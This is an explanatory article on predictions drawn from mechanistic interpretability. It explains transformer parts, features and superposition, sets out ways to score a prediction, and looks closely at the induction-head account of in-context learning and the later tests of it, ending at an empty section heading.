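# Behavioral predictions derived from mechanistic interpretability and how they fared

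## What a prediction from inside a network is, and how to score one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by identifying its internal parts and what they compute. A neural network is a long calculation controlled by adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them or more. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the network's outputs on example data. Because no programmer writes the resulting procedure, researchers have to work it out from the trained weights or from the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input.

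Explanations of this kind are easy to produce and hard to check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods returned plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. (The title refers to a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without a statistical correction, found activity linked to social emotions.) Prediction offers a way to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one, because a correct explanation should let researchers predict what the network will do in a case nobody has looked at yet. Here, "prediction" means a testable expectation that a researcher derives from a theory. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, distinguish this scientific sense from the usage in machine learning, where researchers also call a model's ordinary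 output its "prediction".

### The parts of a network

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 2 higher than the logit for "Rome", "Paris" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

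Most current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same form. At every token position, the network keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream (4,096 numbers is a common length for mid-sized models). Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the final state is the starting state plus the sum of the layers' contributions. Researchers can therefore examine what one part contributed and what happens without it. Subtracting its contribution from the final state doesn't show the full effect of removing it, because every later layer would compute from the altered stream.

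Most of the computation happens in attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It gives each available position a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a mix of information from those positions, weighted accordingly, to the stream. Some heads put most of their weight on the token just before the current one. Others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to be predicted next. Neurons are in the other half of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron computes a number from the stream at one position, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Older image networks such as InceptionV1 also have layers and neurons, but no tokens or attention heads.

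### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents some property of the input or output. If $h$ is the list of activations and $d$ is the feature's direction, the strength of the feature is the dot product $d \cdot h$. A single neuron is the special case in which $d$ has only one nonzero entry.

A prediction can sometimes be based on what a single neuron responds to. In *Zoom In*, an essay about InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described neurons that respond to curves at one orientation, and another that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called neurons like the last one polysemantic. Such neurons make connections hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could link any of 25 pairs of meanings.

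Olah and colleagues attributed the mixing to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across many neurons. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/64, so a measurement along one picks up little of the other, and the interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

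Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, reversed position in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and argued that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

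A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that carry out one identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues traced the curve detectors back to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an early detector to a later one form a 5-by-5 grid. When both detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the curve. The weights are negative when the orientations are opposite. So a later detector fires when small pieces of curve line up into a larger one. The researchers then set all the weights by hand to follow that rule, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

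### Changing a network from the inside

Ablation removes a part of a network, or fixes its output at a constant such as its average over many inputs, to see how behavior changes. If performance drops, the part was probably useful. If performance doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts may do the same job or compensate for the loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this problem as one of the main obstacles to causal explanations.

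Activation patching is a more targeted swap. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and saves the activations from the first. The researcher then runs the second input again and replaces one head's output with the saved output from the first. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the head probably carries information about which landmark the text names.

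Steering adds a chosen direction $d$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, giving $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A neuron similarly adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered with these vectors and found that they worked about as well as vectors from trained methods.

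### The falsifiability claim in *Zoom In*

When *Zoom In* appeared, researchers had no agreed way to judge an interpretation. Some wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted studies of whether the explanations help users. Olah and colleagues proposed following natural science instead, by studying the network empirically and making falsifiable claims about it. They argued that claims about circuits easily meet this standard, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if its weights change.

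In the essay, Olah and colleagues point out that claims about the behavior of a very small circuit become questions of mathematics. Given the weights into a neuron, anyone can calculate what halving one of them does to that neuron. Predicting how the same edit changes the network's final answer is much riskier, because the effect has to pass through every later layer, including parts that nobody has examined. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a whole model, and they hope that the large statements could be broken down into small ones with enough effort. For a four-layer circuit that detects dog heads, they describe the mechanism but leave the weight edits for a future article.

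Six years later, Lee and colleagues asked that interpretability claims be reproducible and predictive as well as falsifiable. They rated four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, and none met all three standards.

### What there is to predict

Some predictions concern the course of training, such as when a part will form and how behavior will change when it does. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, using nine training runs per size with different random seeds. This kind of attention tended to emerge around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. The timing is regular enough that someone could use Trott's curves to forecast the onset in a tenth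 run without any theory of what the heads are for. We should credit a mechanistic theory when it lets us forecast something we can't forecast from the curves, such as the effect of changing the training data.

Other predictions concern the response to a new input. Lee and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why this is a real test. Suppose that in a translation model's training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron behind the model's choice of masculine words. The training data can't show whether the neuron stands for "doctor" or "male". A sentence about a female doctor can distinguish them, because the two readings lead to opposite predictions about it. Such a sentence is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input absent from the training data.

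The third target is the network's response to an internal change, such as an ablation, a patch, a steering vector or an edit to the weights. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues observe in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) that researchers usually test interpretations this way and rarely on unseen inputs. Success on one target doesn't guarantee success on another. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, so a researcher might forecast the effects of ablations well and still misjudge behavior on new inputs. The reverse also happens, because an internal pattern can correlate with behavior without causing it.

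### Grades and scoring questions

How strongly a successful prediction supports a mechanistic account depends partly on when the researchers committed to it. An advance prediction records the expected result before anyone runs the test, for example in a dated preregistration or an earlier paper. A guided test is one that researchers chose because of a mechanistic account but reported only afterwards, so there is no earlier record of what they expected. A paper that presents a hypothesis and its confirmation together normally belongs in this second category, since the researchers may well have expected the result but readers can't tell. An after-the-fact explanation fits a mechanistic account to behavior the researchers already knew about. This is a legitimate way to generate hypotheses (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands), but it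 doesn't test the account.

Four questions help to score a result:

1. Did the researchers record the expectation before the test?
2. How specific was it? "Accuracy will fall" is compatible with far more outcomes than "accuracy will fall by 30 to 40 points on these prompts and hold steady on those".
3. How likely was the result anyway, if the account is wrong?
4. Would a method that ignores the internals have done as well?

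The third question is easy to neglect. One way to answer it is to run the same analysis in a case where the account cannot be right. *The Dead Salmons* does this with 300 sentences from film reviews and a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some of the model's activations still correlated with whether a sentence was positive, at the usual threshold for statistical significance and before any correction for the number of comparisons. The choice of comparison matters too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model short descriptions of neurons, and it predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison passages were random text. That is a real prediction, but random text is seldom close to a neuron's subject, so a loose description could probably score well. Passages close to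 the subject that don't make the neuron fire would be a harder test.

Suppose a model labels film reviews positive or negative, and it gets 8% wrong when the verdict follows the word "but" ("slow, but I loved it"). A researcher finds an attention head that attends strongly to "but" and carries information from the clause after it, but hardly responds to "yet". The researcher records a dated prediction that changing "but" to "yet" in 200 such reviews will raise the error rate to between 35% and 50%. In the test, the error rate is 41%.

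The record shows that the prediction was made in advance, and it is fairly specific. To estimate how likely the result was even if the account is wrong, the researcher tries 50 other one-word swaps unrelated to the account. Five give results in the same window, so a wrong account had roughly a 10% chance of predicting correctly. Suppose a correct account's prediction would succeed 80% of the time, because other parts of the model could interfere. The result is then eight times as likely if the account is right as if it is wrong. Someone who gave the account a 20% chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 4, should now put the odds at 2 to 1, or about 67%.

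The same experiment gives much weaker evidence if the forecast is vaguer or the report is less honest. The second row below assumes that 40 of the 50 unrelated swaps raised the error rate by any amount. The third assumes that the researcher tried five swaps, each with an independent 10% chance of a lucky hit, and reported only one that worked.

| What the researcher did | Chance of success if the account is right | Chance if it is wrong | Ratio | Confidence afterwards, starting from 20% |
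|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded "35% to 50%" | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Recorded "errors will rise" | 100% | 80% | 1.25 | 24% |
| Tried five swaps, reported a hit | at most 100% | 41% | at most 2.4 | at most 38% |

Answering the fourth question requires a separate comparison with a forecaster who has seen only the model's inputs and outputs on ordinary reviews. If that forecaster guesses an error rate of 15%, looking inside the model has clearly helped. If they guess 40%, perhaps because models generally do worse on rarer words, the researcher's prediction is still correct and the account may still be true, but the internals added nothing to the forecast.

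### Failed guesses that go unreported

The third row of the table has a counterpart in the literature as a whole. Suppose researchers make 100 predictions from mechanistic accounts and 30 come true. They publish all 30 successes but only 14 of the 70 failures, or one in five. A reader who counts the published cases would infer a hit rate of 68% (30 of 44), more than double the real rate of 30%, even though no one reported anything false.

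It is hard to establish how often predictions in interpretability succeed, because a failed prediction that nobody wrote down usually leaves no trace. If failures are less likely to be published than successes, the published success rate is too high, and the few published failures deserve more attention than their number suggests. Psychology faced a similar problem in its replication crisis and responded with preregistration, among other reforms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends preregistration for interpretability too. A public record made before the test remains whatever the result, so other researchers can at least count the predictions whose results never appeared.

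## Induction heads and the sudden onset of in-context learning

A language model usually predicts the 500th token of a document better than the 50th, because it has more of the document to work from. Researchers call this improvement, which happens without any change to the weights, in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might produce most of it, even in large transformers. If that is right, an architecture that lets induction heads form sooner should also make in-context learning appear earlier in training. They tested this prediction by building and training such an architecture.

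### How two heads complete a repeated phrase

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) had worked out the mechanism a few months earlier in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. Given the text "Ada Lovelace met Babbage before Ada", with each word treated as one token, the circuit needs two heads to make "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

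Every attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. The dot product of the current position's query with an earlier position's key determines how much weight the earlier position gets, and the head copies that position's value accordingly. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Lovelace" attends one step back and adds a record of "Ada" to the residual stream, so the stream at "Lovelace" now holds both tokens. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Ada" forms a query for "Ada". Its keys come from the record of the preceding token, so the key at "Lovelace" matches. The head attends there and copies "Lovelace", which raises that token's logit.

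A single layer can't do this, because its keys come from a stream that no other head has written to yet. The key at "Lovelace" would be the same whether the word before it was "Ada" or "Countess". Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models copy more crudely. The heads in these models attend to earlier tokens that often follow the current token in general, regardless of what came before them in this text, and this shortcut produces errors.

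Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, later proved a version of this limit. A one-layer transformer can solve the task only if its size (the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision) grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension, as long as the precision grows with the logarithm of the length.

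Their proof turns the task into a communication problem between two people. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them but can't tell Alice which, so Alice has to send at least $k$ bits. Sanford and colleagues interleave Alice's bits with markers that Bob controls, so that the correct induction answer is the bit Bob wants. In a one-layer transformer, Alice's tokens affect that answer only through a few weighted sums per head. Alice could send those sums instead of the bits, so the sums can't fit into far fewer than $k$ bits. The theorem describes how the required model size grows with input length, but leaves a constant unspecified, so it doesn't settle whether a particular one-layer model will fail on a particular length of text.

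The matching rule doesn't depend on which words usually follow which, so induction heads should also work on random tokens, as long as the sequence repeats. Elhage and colleagues ran a random sequence three times over, and the heads attended where predicted. The test was guided, but it was demanding because a head that relied on ordinary word statistics would have failed.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a more quantitative check in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood's researchers replaced each head's attention with an idealized rule and measured how much of the head's usefulness remained, counting the rise in loss from ablating the head as 100%. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, and to the first token by default, recovered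 about 65%. Letting the rule match two consecutive tokens as well recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of that head's usefulness unexplained.

A correction to the 2021 paper suggests something similar. A software bug had hidden some connections between heads, and the corrected diagram shows that two induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token connection was as important as before.

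### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues expanded the work from one small model to 34 models and examined snapshots saved during training. Most of the models had one to six layers with twelve heads per layer, some with MLPs and some without. Six "full-scale" models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They now defined an induction head purely by its copying behavior on repeated random tokens. They had seen signs that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, produces the same behavior through a different internal mechanism. Since success on random tokens was now part of the definition, it could no longer count as evidence for the account.

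They measured in-context learning with a score:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss at the $i$-th token. The loss at one token, measured in nats, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The score is negative when later tokens are easier to predict, so it is simpler to talk about its size. A size of 0.4 nats means that the correct token is typically $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, times as probable at position 500 as at position 50.

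This number jumped early in training, though one might expect it to grow gradually and to be larger in larger models. It was under 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion training tokens, and by about 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also has a small bump there, the only place where it doesn't steadily flatten. The exception was the one-layer model, which formed no induction heads, developed little in-context learning and had no bump. Olsson and colleagues called the transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

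The researchers observed this coincidence but did not predict it. According to the paper's contribution statement, Chris Olah first noticed the bump in a two-layer model, then thought to check which predictions changed most across it, which led him to connect it to in-context learning. The induction-head explanation of the bump therefore came after the fact. It also didn't specify when in training the change would happen, though *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) has since addressed the timing.

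Changes in individual predictions are more specific evidence than two curves that move together. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after the phase change on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the changes involved repeated text. The last token of the repeated phrase "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict, but "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict. "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", and after the phase change the model predicted "Dursley" again.

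A general improvement in the model doesn't explain why its prediction of a token would get worse, but a rule that copies what came last time would produce this mistake. The evidence is still weak, because Olsson and colleagues picked the passage as an illustration and call it anecdotal, and some tokens probably get worse in any stretch of training. The mistake is also evidence of copying, but it doesn't show which part of the network does it. Someone who had never looked inside the network, but had noticed that the model was starting to repeat earlier word pairs, would also have expected trouble with "Mrs Potter".

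### The smeared-key test

One-layer models lack both induction heads and the jump, which suggests a link between the two, but they could differ from deeper models in many other ways. Olsson and colleagues looked for a smaller change that would separate induction from depth. An induction head needs a second layer only because its key has to depend on the preceding token. If the architecture supplies that dependence directly, one layer should be enough.

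Their "smeared key" models replace each key with a mixture of itself and the key one position earlier:

$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $k_j^h$ is the original key of head $h$ at position $j$, and $\alpha^h$ is a single learned number for that head, which the function $\sigma(\alpha) = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$ turns into a proportion between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key. If training pushes the proportion close to 0, the key at "Lovelace" is nearly the key for "Ada", while the value at that position is still "Lovelace". A query for "Ada" then matches the key at "Lovelace" without a previous-token head. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, the modification adds 12 parameters.

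If induction heads were the main mechanism, one-layer models should now go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, some of the improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time.

As predicted, the one-layer smeared-key model developed in-context learning, while the ordinary one-layer model never did. The two-layer smeared-key model developed it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. Olsson and colleagues trained the ordinary and smeared-key models in the same way. They present the smeared-key architecture only at one and two layers, with one training run per model.

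This is the best evidence in the paper about training, because the result followed from the hypothesis and could have gone the other way. It is a guided test rather than an advance prediction. The forecast gave a direction but no size or date, and it hedged about deeper models with "might", so a failure there would have been easy to excuse. Still, looking inside the model clearly contributed to the forecast, since training curves alone would hardly have led anyone to expect that 12 extra numbers would give a one-layer model an ability it otherwise lacks.

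Smearing might have produced the same result even if the account is wrong, because it gives every head access to pairs of neighboring tokens, which could be useful for many things besides induction. Later work on similar changes suggests that this is a real concern.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, mixed each token's keys and values with those of the preceding token to make induction easier. A one-layer model with this change learned a synthetic induction task perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. The change made no difference on a task of memorizing three-token sequences, which doesn't require induction. Both results fit the account well.

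They then trained language models of realistic size. The modified model averaged 38.6 on eight benchmarks at 2.9 billion parameters, against 36.5 for the standard one. The gap was smaller at 19 billion parameters, with averages of 38.8 and 38.1. If the benefit came mainly through better in-context learning, it should be largest when the prompt contains worked examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the smaller modified model scored 37.1% with no examples and 40.9% with five, while the standard model scored 33.1% and 37.3%. Adding examples raised the modified model's score by 3.8 points and the standard model's by 4.1, so the modified model's advantage was no larger with examples than without. This is a single comparison on one exam, and a model also uses context when it reads a question, but the gain doesn't look specific to learning from examples.

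*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a possible reason. It studies Canon layers, which mix information between neighboring tokens at several points in a network. In the early layers they make the induction step easy, just as smeared keys do. But most of the gain comes from later layers, where the mixing helps a model learn tasks in which each step builds on the last. These findings don't overturn the one-layer result from 2022, but they do mean that better performance after smearing is poor evidence for induction heads unless researchers also check that the heads are responsible.

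### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues tested this directly with more than 50,000 attention-head ablations on their small models, removing one head at a time and measuring the loss on 10,000 examples. In the small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. The researchers suggest this happens because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context, so damaging its general knowledge leaves more for context to contribute.

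The other heads serve as a control, since the effect would mean little if removing any head reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues also compared the pattern of damage across individual tokens with the changes during the phase change, and found that removing an induction head resembled the phase change in reverse. One head in the six-layer model without MLPs had the same kind of effect but formed late in training and was not an induction head, which they could not explain.

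For its main ablation results, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" recorded all the attention patterns in a normal run, then deleted one head's output while holding those patterns fixed. This isolates what the head contributes to the output, but it hides any effect on where later heads attend. An induction head relies on a previous-token head to determine where it attends, so this test could make the previous-token head look nearly useless.

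The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, partly because removing a head can disrupt neurons that did not really depend on it. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one particular induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from usual. Olsson and colleagues concluded that in small models without MLPs, in-context learning comes mainly from induction heads, but they called the evidence for small models with MLPs only suggestive.

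Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on the full-scale models. By their estimate, the compute needed for a full set grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 10,000 times as much as the 13-million-parameter one. Instead they looked for individual induction heads in the largest model that do something more abstract than copying. One attends to the matching words in a translation. Another, given lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. With four categories occurring at random, evenly spread attention would have put about 25% there. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than repeat text, but they were selected to illustrate that point and can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

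As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, removing a head from a finished model shows that the model depends on it at that checkpoint, but does not confirm the hypothesis that the head's formation during training caused the ability to develop. The ablations at successive checkpoints partly address this problem in the small models, and the smeared-key test addresses it more directly.

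### Other explanations for the coincidence

Olsson and colleagues raised most of the objections to their own argument. One is that induction heads and in-context learning may share a cause. The phase change may be the point at which a network learns to combine its layers, with induction heads just one product of this among many. The one-layer smeared-key model counts against the strongest version of that idea, because it gained in-context learning without a second attention layer to combine with. But a large model has room for many more kinds of combined heads than a small one. Above some size, those could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do while still appearing at the same time.

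*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tests the causal claim in a toy transformer simple enough to describe with 19 numbers. Three of them make up an induction head, and the loss fell as those three grew. When the researchers let only those three change during training, the head emerged slightly sooner than it had without this restriction. The expectation had been on record since 2022, so this counts as a successful advance prediction. However, the setting was designed for in-context learning and left much less for a rival mechanism to do than ordinary text would.

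Another worry is that an unusual batch of data could have set off the change in many models at once, because Olsson and colleagues trained all models that shared a dataset on the same text in the same order. Runs on a second dataset, made up of books, went through the same transition, which makes this unlikely. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) makes it even less likely, because induction heads still developed when the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in the window where the heads normally emerge.

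Olsson and colleagues saw no scheduled change in training that coincided with the phase change. But their description of the small models puts the phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion they give elsewhere. The learning rate rose until 1.5 billion tokens, so on the earlier estimate the phase change could have begun during that rise. The smeared-key comparison largely avoids this problem, because both versions followed the same schedule and only one had the modification.

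The timing evidence is much coarser for the full-scale models than for the small ones. The small models have 200 snapshots each, while the full-scale models have 14 or 15, each usually taken at twice as many training steps as the one before. In most of the full-scale models, the snapshots nearest the transition fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one of these lies inside the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window, so two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous.

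The most important objection for today's models concerns the score itself. It settles at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model is far better at using a prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, which the score misses because it only compares the loss at token 50 with the loss at token 500. A constant score can also hide a changing mechanism. As training continues, the loss at token 50 keeps falling, so the model has already made the easy gains by that point in the text. To keep the same gap at token 500, it probably has to predict harder tokens correctly, perhaps using parts that formed long after the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their case stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

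The score also differs from what many people mean by in-context learning, which is picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. A head that copies repeated names can improve the score considerably without helping the model pick up a new task. Later work on "function vector" heads, which carry a representation of the task, treats this ability separately from the one the score measures.

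## Later tests of the induction-head account

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked the claim that induction heads form abruptly early in training to the claim that these heads produce much of a model's in-context learning. Later researchers tested the two claims separately. They found ways to predict, and even change, when the heads form. Their conclusions about the heads' role in in-context learning depend mostly on what they measured.

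### Forecasting the onset

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider looked for a formula that dates the onset before training starts. They varied the batch size $B$, which is the number of text sequences a model processes between weight updates, and the context length $C$, which is the number of tokens in each sequence. They tracked how strongly each head attended to the right token in repeated random text, and took the first bend in that curve as the onset. Their fit for the number of training tokens at onset was:

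$$N \approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the other two factors are about 5.7 and 13.9, so induction heads should start to form after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, the factors are about 79 and 18, so they should start to form after about 800 million tokens, but only 390 updates. Larger batches increase the number of tokens before onset but reduce the number of updates.

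Model size had no detectable effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at r = .986 across 35 runs, but the researchers had used all of those runs to fit the formula. They trained 29 of the models themselves, none larger than 350 million parameters. The other six were Pythia models, which all share the settings of the second example above, so the evidence on models above 350 million parameters comes from a single combination of batch size and context length.

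Aoyama and colleagues also tested the formula on held-out runs, fitting it to 28 runs and predicting the other seven, and repeated this five times. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in onset. These forecasts were good, but probably easier than forecasts for a truly new setting, because when a Pythia model was held out, the fitted runs usually included other Pythia models. In runs with three random seeds at a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, onset came at about 3,200 updates, or 53 million tokens, somewhat later than the 46 million the formula predicted.

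The formula uses training settings and includes nothing about attention or copying, so its success is not evidence for the mechanism. It is better seen as a simple baseline that a mechanistic forecast of timing would have to beat.

The mechanism helps explain why the formula fails at short context lengths. For a batch size and context length of 16, the formula gives an onset of about 9 million tokens, but no induction heads formed at context lengths of 16 or less, even after a billion tokens. More than 95% of text chunks that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so a head that completes repeated pairs would rarely be useful. The formula may also fail at very long contexts, where the onset seemed to come later again. The researchers suspect that the right earlier token is harder to find when there are more tokens to search.

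They tested the role of repetition more directly by training 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled two statistics. Frequency was how often a token recurs in the same sequence, and reliability was how often a recurring token is followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability 0.9, but not when the values were swapped, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. The mechanism implies this result, because copying the previous continuation helps prediction only if that continuation is usually right. This was a guided test, but a forecast based only on the number of repeated pairs would have wrongly predicted the same outcome for both texts.

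### Why the change is abrupt

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the jump in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each input showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the two characters. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the model had to find the third image's label in the input. It first learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

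To find out what was slowing the model's learning, the researchers used a method they call clamping. From the first training step, they fixed some activations at the values a finished circuit would produce, so the model had to learn only the rest. Fixing the first layer's attention to the previous token barely changed the shape of the curve. Fixing the first layer's whole contribution shortened the jump from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. The curve became roughly smooth only when a single part remained to be learned. They identified three such parts: the first layer's copying of information one position forward, the match between query and key in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output.

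A simplified version of their toy model shows why parts that each learn smoothly on their own can produce a jump together. Suppose the output is a product $abc$, the correct output is 1, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate $bc(1-abc)$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If $a$ is 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the rate is 0.9. Each number therefore changes slowly until the others have grown, and then all three speed up.

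These guided tests also used the decomposition to distinguish delays that look the same on the training curve. Adding more kinds of character or more labels postponed the jump, but more characters slowed only matching, while more labels slowed only copying. Singh and colleagues also predicted that a larger vocabulary may make copying harder in language models and so delay induction heads, but they didn't predict by how much.

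Their model also shows how redundancy can make an ablation study misleading. Removing the strongest head from the trained model reduced accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and removing any other head barely reduced it. Yet the model still scored 98% when the strongest head was the only second-layer head left on.

### Moving the onset by reweighting data

If repeated text drives the formation of induction heads, giving it more or less weight in training should change when they form. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this in a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. They first estimated how the model's heads would respond if a given token counted for slightly more in training. They randomly perturbed a head's weights around their trained values and measured how the overall loss covaried with the loss on that token. One pattern in the results linked repeated sequences to the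 induction circuit.

They then trained new models, multiplying the loss on the tokens most strongly tied to that pattern by zero, one, two or four, with four runs for each weight. They predicted that a weight of zero would delay or prevent the circuit's formation and that higher weights would speed it up. Higher weights did speed it up, and at zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Models with the fourfold weight often had three induction heads, while ordinary models typically had one and sometimes two.

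This is another guided test, though a demanding one because the researchers intervened on training itself. They may not have needed their calculation. Someone who knew what induction heads do could have proposed reducing the weight of every token that completes a repeated pair and would probably have made the same forecast.

In a second experiment by Wang and Murfet, models changed their behavior as predicted, but not for the predicted reason. If the training data fits both rules, a model trained to recognize properly nested brackets can learn either to check the nesting or only to count opening and closing brackets. To favor nesting, the researchers added examples meant to make the counting solution more complex, as measured by how tightly the loss constrains the weights. The measure instead fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. Models still shifted toward nesting, with mean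 accuracy on strings where the two rules give different answers rising from 0.31 to 0.50 over 100 runs. Examples designed to favor counting worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* extends data interventions to Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The researchers estimated which training samples most influenced the induction heads. Many were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX. Deleting up to 10% of the samples, chosen by influence, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating such samples made them develop faster. Random deletions and additions had no such effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way, so these samples mainly affected how quickly the heads developed.

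In-context learning rose and fell with induction heads in these experiments, which the researchers take as causal evidence that it depends on them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that repetitive text affects the heads. Repetitive text could teach a model several ways to use context, so changing the amount of it doesn't isolate the effect of induction heads.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a separate component for copying. When tested on random sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. This fits the account well, since induction heads are less useful when another component already does the copying.

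### Two measures of in-context learning

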